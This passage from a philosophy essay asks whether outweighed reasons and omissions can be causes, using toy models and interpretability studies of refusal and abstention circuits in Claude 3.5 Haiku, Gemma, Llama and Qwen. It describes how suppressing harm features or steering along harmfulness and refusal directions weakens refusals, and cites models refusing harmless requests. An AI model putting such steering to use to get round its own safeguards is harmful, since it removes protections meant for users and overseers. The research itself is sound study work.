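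The argument about time doesn't apply to a language model that answers without writing out any reasoning, because such a model goes through much the same operations for each token, however closely matched the considerations are. The argument about strength does apply, but it proves a little less than Payton suggests. A 13-ampere fuse carrying 1 ampere would have blown if the current had been 50. So whether the fuse blows depends on the current, but it would be odd to say that the 1 ampere caused it to stay intact. It stayed intact because the current was *only* 1 ampere. Similarly, Payton's test shows that Ruth refused partly because the visit mattered no more to her than it did. The con-reason is therefore part of the causal explanation, but its weakness, rather than the con-reason itself, helped to cause the refusal. Payton allows that describing someone's con-reasons might give information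 about the causes of her action even if the con-reasons are not themselves causes.

### Motivational strength

Payton takes his account of causal strength from Alfred Mele. A desire to do something inclines the agent, to some degree, to do it, to try to do it, or to get into a position to do it, and the strength of the desire is the degree of this inclination. Each such desire, or whatever physically realises it, helps to produce an attempt to satisfy it. A desire can therefore have a definite strength even when the agent acts on a different one. If "strongest" just meant "the one acted on", it would be trivial that people act on their strongest desires.

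Payton notices a difficulty. His desire for a nap inclines him towards napping, but a con-reason has to bear on what he did, which was to work. He answers that whatever inclines him towards a nap inclines him away from working to the same degree. This is plausible if there are only two options. If he is also thinking of going for a walk, a stronger desire to nap will draw him away from both walking and working. The same is true of a language model, because the probabilities of all its possible replies add up to 1. If L makes an answer more probable, the other replies together must become less probable. But some of that decrease may be in replies that ask the nurse a question, so the refusal's probability may fall by less than the answer's rises.

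Philosophers disagree about how closely motivational strength is tied to action. In later work on self-control, Mele asks whether somebody can, for a significant stretch of time, be most strongly motivated to do one thing and able to do it, yet intentionally do something else. He compares his own theory with one by Sripada, who offers evidence that this is possible. Even the close connection that Mele considers doesn't require success. In one of his examples, Joe is most strongly motivated to dribble a ball with his left hand while tossing another into the air with his right, and Mele counts it as enough that Joe is trying to do this.

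In people, a consideration's deliberative strength can differ from its motivational strength. Someone may judge that she has more reason to work and still be more strongly moved to nap. In a network, the fairly clear counterpart of motivational strength is how far a state shifts the probabilities of the possible replies. It is less clear that the state also has deliberative strength, because that requires the model to *take* the consideration to count for something. On the demanding view, we might have to say that H overpowered L without outweighing it. On the permissive view, the size of the shift may be enough to count as the consideration's weight.

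### A toy model

A small invented example, which does not describe any actual language model, shows how an outweighed consideration can have effects. It uses the earlier formula for two opposing features, with both weights set to 1 and a constant added. With $H$ and $L$ now standing for the strengths of the features, the model computes

$$s = H - L - 1, \qquad P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

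The function $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 into one half, so the model is more likely to refuse than to answer whenever the score is above 0. Because of the constant $-1$, it refuses only 27% of the time when both features are 0.

Suppose the nurse's first message gives $H = 3$ and $L = 1$. The score is 1, and the chance of a refusal is 73%. She then explains in detail why her ward needs the figure, which raises $L$ to 4 while $H$ stays at 3. The score falls to $-2$ and the chance of a refusal falls to 12%, so the model will now probably answer.

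This has the same structure as Ruben's case of the growing con-reason, but the puzzle doesn't arise. $H$ has the same strength in both conversations and adds 3 to the score each time. Its effect on the reply differs because the reply depends on the total. $H = 3$ makes a refusal the likelier reply only if $L$ is below 2, so it was never sufficient on its own. Nothing blocks $H$ in the second conversation either. With $L$ at 4 and no $H$, the score would be $-5$ and the chance of a refusal less than 1%. $H$ raises that chance to 12% even though it is outweighed.

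In the first conversation, $L$ is the outweighed consideration. Without it, the score would be 2 and the chance of a refusal 88%. $L$ lowers that chance by 15 percentage points, but a refusal is more likely either way. If the software always picks the more likely reply, the model refuses with or without $L$, just as Ruben's determined ass goes to the same pile with or without the other one. Raising $L$ to 4 would still change the reply, so $L$ passes Payton's test. If the software picks at random according to the probabilities, even $L = 1$ affects how often the model refuses. In 100 runs, the nurse would get an answer about 27 times, instead of about 12 times without $L$.

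Those 27 answers are a further problem for the assumption that the stronger reason suffices for the action it favours. In each of them, $H$ contributed more than $L$, but the model did what $L$ favours. This happened by chance, not through weakness of will. The answers also support Ruben's first premise, because the same two features, at the same strengths, precede both the answers and the refusals, and which feature favours what the model did depends only on the random draw. But in a network this premise seems to help the causalist. Nobody doubts that both features are states that can have effects, so the remaining question is whether they have the right effects. In the toy model, both change the same score, so there is no need for a separate causal chain that ends in regret.

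The example shows only that a causal account of con-reasons can be consistent. A real model might not add up its considerations, so researchers would have to measure how its features compete.

### Summing and gating

In the toy model, $L$ pushes against $H$. It might instead switch off the influence of $H$, which engineers call *gating*. Philosophers make a parallel distinction between outweighing a reason, which leaves it at full strength, and undercutting it, which removes some or all of that strength. Suppose Ruth finds out that her colleague was late because the police had closed the road. The late return then counts much less against him, or not at all. The hospital visit, by contrast, does not excuse the late return, however urgent the visit is, so it leaves that reason at full strength.

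In a gated version of the toy model, the score would be

$$s = H\left(1 - \frac{L}{3}\right) - 1$$

for values of $L$ from 0 to 3. When $L$ reaches 3, the bracket is 0 and $H$ has no influence. Suppose that it stays at 0 for any higher $L$. The two versions then compare as follows.

| $H$ | $L$ | Summing: score | Summing: chance of refusal | Gating: score | Gating: chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
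| 3 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 27% | −1 | 27% |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 88% | −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 3 | −4 | 2% | −1 | 27% |

When $H$ is 3, the two versions agree for every value of $L$ up to 3, so a researcher who varied only $L$ within that range could not tell them apart. She could distinguish them by holding $L$ at 3 and raising $H$. In a summing model, a large enough $H$ would overcome $L$ and make refusals likely again, while in a gated model raising $H$ would make no difference. She could also set $H$ to 0 and vary $L$. A summing model would refuse even less often as $L$ rose, but a gated model would not change, because there would be no contribution from $H$ to switch off.

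The researcher should compare scores, not percentages. Even in the summing version, raising $H$ from 0 to 3 adds 61 percentage points to the chance of a refusal when $L$ is 1, but only 11 points when $L$ is 4. This difference arises only because probabilities change slowly near 0 and 1, but it could easily be mistaken for gating. If $p$ is the chance of a refusal, the score is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rises by 3 in both cases. With a real model, she would first have to decide what to count as a refusal, since a model can begin one in many ways.

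$L$ may also weaken $H$ itself. If the model represents nurses as less likely than other users to misuse the figure, the feature for harm may be weaker once the user has said that she is a nurse. The researcher can check for this by holding $H$ fixed and varying $L$. If the chance of a refusal no longer changes, the whole effect of $L$ went through $H$.

All of these arrangements are plausible for the nurse. Her patients' needs favour answering in their own right, which suggests summing. Her training makes misuse less likely, which suggests a weaker $H$. A model might also have learned that worries about dangerous doses don't apply to people who work in hospitals, which suggests gating. But $L$ is clearly a con-reason in Ruben's sense, something that favoured answering but was outweighed, only in the summing version. In the gated version, $L$ removes an objection to answering but doesn't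 itself favour answering.

Gating gives a causalist another reply to Ruben's point about feeling thwarted. Ruth's discovery that the road was closed stops the late return from influencing her, but she has no reason to feel frustrated. So one consideration can block another's influence without the agent feeling thwarted.

### What counts as a cause

Ruben accepts that having a con-reason lowers the probability of what the agent does, but he denies that we have to interpret this causally. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what causation is.

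On the simplest probabilistic theory, a cause raises the probability of its effect. $L$ lowers the probability of a refusal, so on this theory it can't have caused the refusal. It raised the probability of an answer, but the model didn't answer. Peter Menzies and Huw Price's theory gives the same result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, they hold that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. Strengthening $L$ would not be an effective way to make the model refuse.

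But *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* notes that some familiar counterexamples to the simplest theory involve causes that fail to raise the probability of their effects. Humphreys, in *Scientific Explanation*, allows for causes that lower it. In one example, Albert catches bubonic plague, which without treatment kills between 50% and 90% of those infected. Doctors give him tetracycline, an antibiotic that reduces the risk of death to between 5% and 10%, but he dies. It would be absurd to say that he died because of the plague and the tetracycline. Humphreys says that Albert died *because of* the plague and *despite* the tetracycline. He calls the plague a contributing cause and the tetracycline a counteracting cause. Ruben also describes people as acting because of some reasons and in spite of others, but he doesn't think that "in spite of" has to report a cause.

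Humphreys applies the same pattern where chance plays no part. Several influences increase the Earth's angular momentum, while friction from the tides slows the Earth's rotation. The increase occurs despite the friction, which acts all the time. Similarly, the toy model's score is 1 because $H$ adds 3, despite $L$ subtracting 1. But Humphreys would not give con-reasons the explanatory role that Payton gives them. For him, the contributing causes alone explain the effect, and we learn from the counteracting causes whether the contributing ones had to overcome any opposition.

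Summing and gating also differ on his view. Humphreys takes from John Stuart Mill the idea that a genuine cause has its effect whatever the other circumstances are. If it needs another factor, the cause is the combination. $H$ meets this condition in the summing version, where it raises the score whatever $L$ is. In the gated version, it raises the score only while $L$ is below 3, so by Mill's standard the cause is $H$ together with a low $L$.

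James Woodward's *interventionism* gives con-reasons their clearest causal role. On this account, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a "surgical" change, one that can affect the second variable only through the first. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle isn't a cause of the storm. If patients given a drug recover only because taking any pill encourages them, the drug didn't cure them, and giving it wasn't a surgical change because it affected their recovery by another route.

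According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal effect of a variable can then be defined as a difference in the expected outcome between two interventions:

$$E\big[Y \mid do(X = x),\, B\big] - E\big[Y \mid do(X = x'),\, B\big]$$

Here $do(X = x)$ means that an intervention sets $X$ to the value $x$, and $B$ stands for the background circumstances. Let $Y$ be 1 if the toy model refuses and 0 if it answers. When $H$ is 3, setting $L$ to 1 instead of 0 changes the expected value of $Y$ from 0.88 to 0.73, so the causal effect of $L$ is $-0.15$. A negative effect is just as much a causal effect as a positive one. The size of the effect depends on the background. If $H$ were 10, the same change in $L$ would lower the chance of a refusal by only about 0.02 percentage points.

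Ruben can't dismiss such an effect as a mere correlation, because interventions exclude correlations like the one between the needle and the storm. But he could fairly object that these claims describe what changing $L$ does in general, whereas he wants to know what the con-reason caused on the particular occasion when the agent acted. Suppose that the software always picks the likelier reply and that the model refuses with $L$ at 1. It would also have refused with $L$ at 0, so the refusal didn't depend on the presence of $L$. It did depend on $L$ being below 2, and in that sense the low level of $L$ helped to cause it, much as the low current kept the fuse intact. The presence of $L$ also made the score 1 instead of 2 on that occasion. Ruben asked what a con-reason could cause when the action is the same without it. In the toy model, a con-reason can change how close the agent comes to acting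 otherwise.

Interventionists also distinguish *total* causes from *direct* ones, and a con-reason can be a direct cause of a refusal even when removing it from the prompt doesn't change how often the model refuses. People who want dangerous information sometimes pretend to be nurses, so the sentence "I am a nurse" might raise both $L$ and $H$ by 1. The score would stay the same, and so would the refusal rate if a researcher deleted the sentence. The sentence has no total effect on the refusals, but $L$ still has a direct effect, which the researcher would find by holding $H$ fixed and changing $L$.

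There may be no single answer to whether $L$ is a cause. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation and thinks philosophers should describe the many ways in which events can be connected. *Metaphysics of Causation* likewise finds that no theory fully reduces causation to something else, but that some theories separate useful concepts such as total, contributing and actual cause. On this approach, $L$ can be a cause of the score and of the chance of a refusal without being a cause of the refusal itself. Ruben's argument is most convincing if a reason could relevantly cause only the action it favours.

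*Process* theories, an alternative to interventionism, require causes to be connected to their effects by a continuous physical process that transfers something like energy. A network's features meet this condition when they change a score, because electrical events in a chip connect the two. The condition is harder to meet when the supposed effect is that something didn't happen. If $L$ rises to 4 and the model answers the nurse, an interventionist can say that $L$ prevented a refusal, but a process theorist can't connect $L$ to a refusal that never occurred.

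## Whether a reason can cause something not to be done

When the model refuses, it apologises and doesn't give the nurse the figure she asked for. Either can happen without the other. A model that changed the subject would withhold the figure without apologising. Conversely, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a reply in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, outlined how to make a bomb and then added that it couldn't give detailed instructions.

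The apology is an event, so a causalist can ask what caused it. But not giving the nurse the figure seems to be the absence of an event, and Davidson's account was designed for things that happen. Focusing on the apology doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the possible harm (H) counts against giving the figure and doesn't particularly favour apologising. If H can cause only events, it may be unable to cause the figure not to be given, which is the one thing H is a reason for.

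### Looking for an event

Philosophers call not doing something an *omission*, and usually call it *refraining* when it is intentional. Sometimes refraining is plainly an event. In *Negative Agency*, Clarke gives the example of a street mime who holds a pose for several minutes, constantly adjusting her muscles. Her not moving is her act of holding still, described negatively.

Michael Smith, who defends a theory close to Davidson's, treats all refraining this way. Someone who decides not to take a chocolate has to keep her arm somewhere other than the box, and her desires and beliefs cause it to be there. Clarke objects that her arm may simply be hanging at her side, where gravity keeps it. The fact that she could move it if she wanted to doesn't show that her desires keep it there, since she could also move the chocolates, and her desires aren't causing them to stay in the box.

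Payton argued in 2018 that every omission is identical with some bodily movement, in a broad sense that includes keeping still, though the movement need not be an action. His book *Negative Actions* (2021) defends the more general claim that intentionally not doing something is a genuine event, so a theory of actions as events can cover it. Clarke objects to the 2018 version with the case of a doctor who dines at a restaurant when she should be giving a patient a life-saving injection. The patient dies because she didn't give it. But if she hadn't been dining, she would have been dancing and the patient would still have died, so the death doesn't depend on the dining.

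Bacchini (2018), in *Reconciling omissions and causalism*, suggests that an omission is *realised* by what the agent does instead, but isn't identical with it. Someone who doesn't go to New York on Monday must spend the day some other way, perhaps watching television in San Francisco or going to Rome. Either would realise the same omission, just as scarlet and crimson are both ways of being red.

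This fits a chat model better than it fits people. Bacchini has to treat people who are asleep or in a coma as a special case, but while a model is generating a reply, there is always an event to realise the omission. The software picks a token at every step, so a model that isn't giving the figure is producing something else, even if that is only the marker that ends its reply. Clarke's objection still counts against *identifying* the omission with that event, because the nurse would also have gone without the figure if the model had apologised in different words.

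### Sartorio's objection

Even if the effect is an event, causalists may have named the wrong cause. Carolina Sartorio argued this in "Omissions and Causalism" (2009), using a case that Shepherd sets out in detail in *Causalism and Intentional Omission*. A child is drowning in a pond. A woman considers jumping in, decides not to, and eats an ice cream instead. Causalists would naturally say that her intention not to jump in caused her not to jump in.

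Sartorio compares this with the explanation of the child's death, which was caused by the agent not jumping in rather than by her eating the ice cream. Sartorio thinks that, similarly, the agent's failure to form an intention to jump in caused her not to jump in. The agent also formed the opposite intention, but that made no difference, because without an intention to jump she would have stayed on the bank anyway. On this view, one omission causes another, and the mental event that causalists rely on doesn't cause the agent's failure to jump in.

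This explanation doesn't distinguish her from somebody who never noticed the child, since that person also formed no intention to jump in. Sartorio answers that the agent's failure to form the intention was intentional, because she deliberated and voluntarily didn't form it. Shepherd replies that people often deliberate without settling anything. While watching basketball, he wonders whether to fetch a beer, gets distracted, and forms no intention either way, but he doesn't intentionally omit to form one. Clarke adds in *Reply to Sartorio* that explaining why one omission is intentional by appealing to another intentional omission threatens a regress.

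Bacchini uses realisation to answer Sartorio's argument. The agent's not intending to jump in had to take some particular form, in this case intending not to jump in. If the intention realises the omission to intend, we don't have to choose which of them was the cause, just as we don't have to choose whether a bull charged at a scarlet cape because it was scarlet or because it was red.

In the toy model of the nurse's case, a single score determined the chances of both replies, so the lack of a push to answer was not a separate fact that could be the cause instead. Sartorio's objection would be stronger against a network in which one pathway promotes an answer and another promotes an apology, since the first might fail whatever the second did.

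Clarke's own theory avoids treating absences as effects. He holds that intentionally not doing something requires an intention that causes some of what the agent thinks or does afterwards. He imagines that Diana decides not to save a drowning child, and that neuroscientists then activate a chip in her brain that causes everything she does next. She doesn't jump in, but Clarke denies that her omission is intentional, because her intention had no influence on what followed.

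Shepherd thinks this requires influence without specifying which influence matters. On his account, the intention must cause a *disposition* not to do the thing, whether or not any temptation ever triggers it. This is easy to apply to the model. A state that carries H can lower the probability of the figure, and so change what the model is disposed to do, even if the model would probably have withheld the figure anyway.

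In *Negative Agency*, Clarke also offers conditions he thinks are sufficient for refraining from an action. The agent is able to do it and believes she is, she intends not to, her intention prevents the action without depriving her of control, and she is aware that she isn't doing it. By prevention he means that the intention interferes with a process, such as deliberation, that would otherwise have led to the action. A network could meet the prevention condition, but it is much harder to say whether a model believes it could give the figure or is aware of withholding it. These conditions aren't necessary, though. Clarke has refrained from smoking for twenty years, but he was asleep or not tempted for much of that time, and he doubts that any causal explanation of the usual kind covers the whole period.

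### Prevention and double prevention

Clarke (2012), in *Absence of action*, holds that an absence is nothing and is reluctant to count absences as causes, but allows that prior events can result in somebody's omitting to act. Sartorio's later book *Causation and Free Will* treats causation as a relation that absences can enter into, and uses it to explain sensitivity to reasons. Suppose you walk past a pond where nobody is in trouble. You would have stopped for a drowning child, and on her view the absence of that reason to stop is among the causes of your walking on. Sartorio (2018) emphasizes "causal or actually explanatory facts", which accommodates readers who accept absences in explanations but not as causes.

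The usual objection to counting absences as causes is that it gives an event too many causes. If a plant died because the gardener didn't water it, it also seems to have died because the Queen didn't. But a causalist can't rule out absences altogether, because much ordinary causation depends on them.

Ned Hall's "Two Concepts of Causation" (2004) illustrates this with an example. Billy is escorting Suzy as she flies to bomb a target. An enemy pilot approaches and would shoot her down, but Billy shoots him down first, and Suzy bombs the target. Billy's shot is *prevention*, since it stops the enemy from attacking. It is also *double prevention*, because it stops something that would have stopped the bombing. Without Billy there would have been no bombing, but he may have been miles from the target, and nothing passed from his guns to Suzy's bombs. Hall concludes that we have two concepts of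 causation. Billy's shot is a cause in the sense that the bombing *depended* on it, but it didn't help to *produce* the bombing.

Jonathan Schaffer argues in "Causes Need Not Be Physically Connected to Their Effects" (2004) that such gaps between cause and effect are everywhere. Pulling the trigger of a gun moves a catch that was holding back a spring, rather than pushing the bullet. A nerve signal likewise makes a muscle contract by removing an obstacle. When you raise your arm, the signal makes the muscle cells release calcium, which shifts a protein that was blocking the places where one kind of filament can grip another. The filaments then pull past each other, using energy already stored in the muscle.

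So anyone who denies that double prevention is causation must also deny that a person's decision ever causes her arm to move. Davidson's account would then fail for bodily movements as well as omissions. Hall could reply that decisions cause movements in his sense of causation as dependence. That seems to be all a causalist needs, but refusals can depend on reasons in the same sense, so it gives her no ground for excluding them.

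### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found something very similar to Hall's case when they studied *abstention*, in which a model declines to answer a factual question because it doesn't know the answer or is unsure. They built a second model, with 30 million features, that approximates how Claude 3.5 Haiku works, and used it to trace which features influence which on a given prompt. The resulting diagrams are hypotheses, which they tested by intervening on the original model. They say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes.

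In one prompt, they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer. Nobody well known has that name. The model had written that he plays pickleball when it was given only the start of a sentence to complete, without a conversation format. When prompted as a chat assistant, it replied with an apology and wrote that it couldn't find a record of him.

They traced the first word of the apology. One pathway, from sport-related features, pushed the model to name a sport. It was outweighed by a parallel pathway through a group of "can't answer" features, which also respond to text in which an assistant questions the premise of a request or admits to lacking information. These features got part of their input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model seems to begin every conversation with some push towards declining.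 "Unfamiliar name" features added to that push, and they too seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared.

When the prompt asked about Michael Jordan instead, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these inhibited the "can't answer" group. This is double prevention, in which recognising Jordan corresponds to Billy, the "can't answer" features to the enemy pilot, and the pathway that names a sport to Suzy. In the Batkin case nothing corresponds to Billy, so the "can't answer" features block the pathway that names a sport.

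The results of the interventions mostly fit this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make it decline. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity to have interesting effects, and Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

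They also asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named the paper that introduced AlexNet, which he didn't write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a member of their own team, the model declined. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" group. Inhibiting the "known" features strongly enough made the model decline. Activating them on the Batson prompt made it invent a paper.

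An invented example makes the structure easier to see. Let $K$ be how strongly the model recognises the name, from 0 to 1, and let

$$U = \max(0,\, 1 - K), \qquad C = \max(0,\, 2 + U - 3K)$$

Here $U$ stands for the "unfamiliar name" features and $C$ for the "can't answer" features. The 2 is the default push, and $-3K$ is the inhibition. Suppose the model declines whenever $C$ is above 1.5.

| Prompt and intervention | $K$ | $U$ | $C$ | Reply |
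|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 0 | 1 | 3 | declines |
| Batkin, $K$ set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | answers |
| Batkin, $U$ set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | declines |
| Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 | answers |
| Jordan, $U$ set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | answers |
| Karpathy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | answers |
| Karpathy, $K$ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | declines |

The numbers reproduce most of the findings, including the surprising one about Jordan. Setting $U$ to 1 has no effect there because the inhibition from $K$ is strong enough to cancel both the default and the added input from $U$. So the finding doesn't show that the "unfamiliar name" features have no effect on other prompts. The third row matters more for the question about reasons. If Claude 3.5 Haiku works like that, it would have declined the Batkin question even without a feature for unfamiliar names, because nothing had switched off the default. A later audit of known-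 and unknown-entity features examined whether models use such features in ordinary operation.

### Not knowing, and nothing coming to mind

Suppose a doorman admits only people he recognises. When he notices that he doesn't know a stranger and turns him away, his reason is that he doesn't know him. A turnstile that stays locked until it reads a valid card also keeps the stranger out, but the missing card isn't the turnstile's reason for anything. In the Batkin case, the model may be like the doorman and represent its own ignorance, or it may be like the turnstile and just lack a recognition that would have allowed it to answer.

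On Davidson's account, ignorance could be the model's reason for apologizing if some state represents that ignorance and causes the apology, as the "unfamiliar name" features might. The absence of a state isn't a belief that one doesn't know. If the default alone was enough to produce the abstention, it looks more like Ruth's refusing everybody after a bad night, which explains her refusals even though she didn't refuse for a reason.

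This may be too quick, because a state can carry information by staying on. While a car's door warning light is lit, the driver can tell that a door is open, because closing the last door would turn the light off. The "can't answer" features could carry the model's ignorance in the same way, since recognising the name would have suppressed them. A follower of Dretske could add that training connected these features to apologies because the model's answers tended to be wrong when nothing suppressed them. This would also allow for misrepresentation. The Karpathy prompt is a plausible example, since the features were mostly suppressed even though the model didn't know the answer. So refusing by default doesn't rule out a represented reason. However, the "can't answer" features lie close to the output and respond to text in which an assistant is already declining. They might carry "I don't know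 this", or only "I am about to decline", which is not a reason for declining.

Neither reading satisfies the demanding view, which requires the model to represent its ignorance as counting against answering. People often don't seem to do this either. When they are asked for the phone number of somebody they have never heard of, they say they have no idea, and all that happened beforehand is that nothing came to mind. A defender of the taking condition could say that they tacitly take this as a reason not to guess, but nothing in the circuit distinguishes tacit taking from a link that training happened to strengthen.

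Clarke and Shepherd would look for something that functions as an intention not to answer. The "can't answer" group is the obvious candidate. It is a positive state, it changes what the model is disposed to say, and on the Batkin prompt it interfered with a process that was leading to the name of a sport. Neither philosopher needs the missing recognition to cause anything. But this identifies only how the model declined. To find the reason, they would still have to ask what the state was a response to. If it was a response to nothing, the model could at most have refrained for no reason.

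Recognising Jordan puts the model in a position to answer, and on Sartorio's later view the absence of that recognition can itself be a cause of the abstention. People who act *on the basis of* an absent reason may need to recognise that it is absent, or it may be enough that they don't recognise any such reason. A default circuit meets only the second, weaker condition. The abstention would then be sensitive to reasons, but there would be no reason *for which* the model abstained. Payton's and Bacchini's theories help less here, because they identify an event that the abstention is, or is realised by, while the puzzle in the Batkin case is about what causes the abstention.

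The objection that there are too many absences also has less force in a network. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to recognise Batkin as a chess player or as any number of other things, but an inactive feature can matter to the abstention only if the weights connect it to the "can't answer" group. The chip holds the network's activations as electrical states, and a low value on one feature is a fact about those activations. An interventionist can treat the value 0 like any other value of $K$, and even a process theorist has something physical to point to. This makes it easier to accept that the missing recognition was a cause, but it doesn't make the missing recognition a *carried consideration*, because a value of 0 can have effects without standing for anything.

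Refusing the nurse because of H would be a simpler case, since features for harmful requests in the same model promote refusal rather than merely failing to prevent it.

Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes have no special problem with omissions, because they never required an event. Anscombe would ask whether the model understood itself to be declining because it didn't know the answer, and we can't tell that from the circuit. Sehon and Dennett would ask what the model does across many questions. If it declined because it didn't know the answer, it should also have declined to name a paper by Karpathy. It answered, so "declines when it doesn't recognise the name" predicts these four replies better than "declines when it doesn't know". On their views, the best-supported reason the model declined the Batkin question is that the name was unfamiliar, though this rule is so simple that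 Dennett might see no need to speak of reasons.

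## What the features behind refusals represent

If the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 were the whole mechanism behind refusals, it would be like a light switch, whose position causes the light to come on but isn't a consideration in favour of having light. For the possible harm (H) to be the model's reason for refusing the nurse, something that represents harm has to lie between her message and the refusal direction, and the refusal has to depend on it. Researchers have since examined the computation between message and refusal direction in several models.

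### From particular harms to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model declined, but it will write an advertisement for either substance alone. So neither word alone triggers the refusal, though the model might have learned to react to the pair.

Researchers traced the steps more fully when they asked Claude how to make a bomb. The word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activated features for making a bomb, which in turn activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features, combined with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant, activated a group of features related to refusals and harmful requests. This group promoted the word "I", which usually begins Claude's refusals.

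To find out whether other refusals have the same structure, the researchers estimated how strongly features are connected without relying on any one prompt. They started from a feature that responds to many kinds of harmful request. The features feeding into it often represented particular harms, such as backdoors in computer systems, and the features it fed into included refusal features deeper in the network. They also traced the refusals of 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential. These fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests that the refusal mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

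The features for particular harms respond mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while the general features respond mainly to harmful requests in conversations. Lindsey and colleagues also found very few refusal features when they trained their feature dictionaries on pretraining text alone. They suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that later training connects these to general features for harmful requests, which then trigger refusals.

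If they are right, the features for particular harms had their content before refusal training, which would support the permissive view. The general features seem to come from the later training, so it is less clear whether they represent harmful requests or only requests of the kind that assistants decline. The features for particular harms are better candidates for carrying H, because they respond to dangers in text where there is nothing to refuse.

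Early in the reply where the same model began to explain how to make a bomb and then stopped, features for bombs were active, but features for harmful requests were weak or inactive. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not yet connected the topic with what the user wanted done. When they strongly activated a feature for *making* a bomb, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse at once. Activating features for bombs in general never made a refusal the most likely outcome at any strength they tried, and raised its probability to 6% at most. So these refusals seem to depend on what the user is asking for and not just on the topic. That is closer to H than a reaction to the name of a drug would be, although a feature for a type of request still does not represent what would happen if the model answered.

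In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found a similar order in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the sparse-autoencoder features closest to the refusal direction at each layer and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the start of a refusal. They called the features that appeared in all seven lists (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) "refusal features" and the rest "harm features".

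They then multiplied the strengths of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. The refusal features' activity fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random sets of 100 times as many features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would begin with "I" fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

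This is good evidence that the category-specific features influence the shared ones. It is weaker evidence that the specific features are about harm, because Yeo and colleagues sorted features by how many categories shared them. A feature that stood for harm in general would have appeared in all seven lists and been counted as a refusal feature. Many of the most influential harm features also matched the word they were active on, so some may only detect dangerous-sounding words. In Llama, changing the harm features alone was mostly not enough to stop refusals.

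### Telling harmfulness from refusal

A feature that detects dangerous words and a feature that represents harmfulness would both be active on most harmful requests. Telling them apart requires requests where the model's behaviour doesn't match the actual harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examines such cases in Llama2 7B, Llama3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using harmless requests that the models refused and harmful requests that they answered. Llama3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, a trading strategy, and how to "sever" one's employment.

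"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" compares a model's activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last of the markers that chat software adds after the message to show that a reply should follow. At each place, the researchers computed the average activations for harmful requests the model had refused and for harmless ones it had answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for mismatched requests, meaning harmful ones the model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the message, the mismatched requests mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, while at the last marker they grouped by whether the model refused them.

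The researchers turned the first measurement into a score. If $\mathbf{h}^l$ is the activation at the end of the message in layer $l$, and $\mathbf{u}^l$ and $\mathbf{v}^l$ are the averages for harmful and harmless requests, then over $N$ layers

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\Big[\cos(\mathbf{h}^l, \mathbf{u}^l) - \cos(\mathbf{h}^l, \mathbf{v}^l)\Big]$$

A positive score means that the request lies closer to the harmful average. The researchers call this score the model's belief about harmfulness, but the term "harm score" doesn't imply that the model has beliefs.

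Among harmless requests that the models refused, the harm score was on the harmless side for 100% in Llama2, 79% in Llama3 and 92% in Qwen2. Most of these refusals therefore occurred even though the models had apparently represented the request as harmless. Among harmful requests that the models answered, the score was on the harmful side for 94% in Llama2, but only 59% in Llama3 and 55% in Qwen2. In the latter two models, many of these answers may have come from a failure to represent the harm at all.

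These scores are still correlations, so the researchers designed a test in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have different effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmless request should therefore get "No", which resembles a refusal. When they steered Qwen2 along the harmfulness direction on harmless requests, its answers changed from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, steering backwards along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while steering backwards along the refusal direction left it at "Certainly". The other two models gave similar results.

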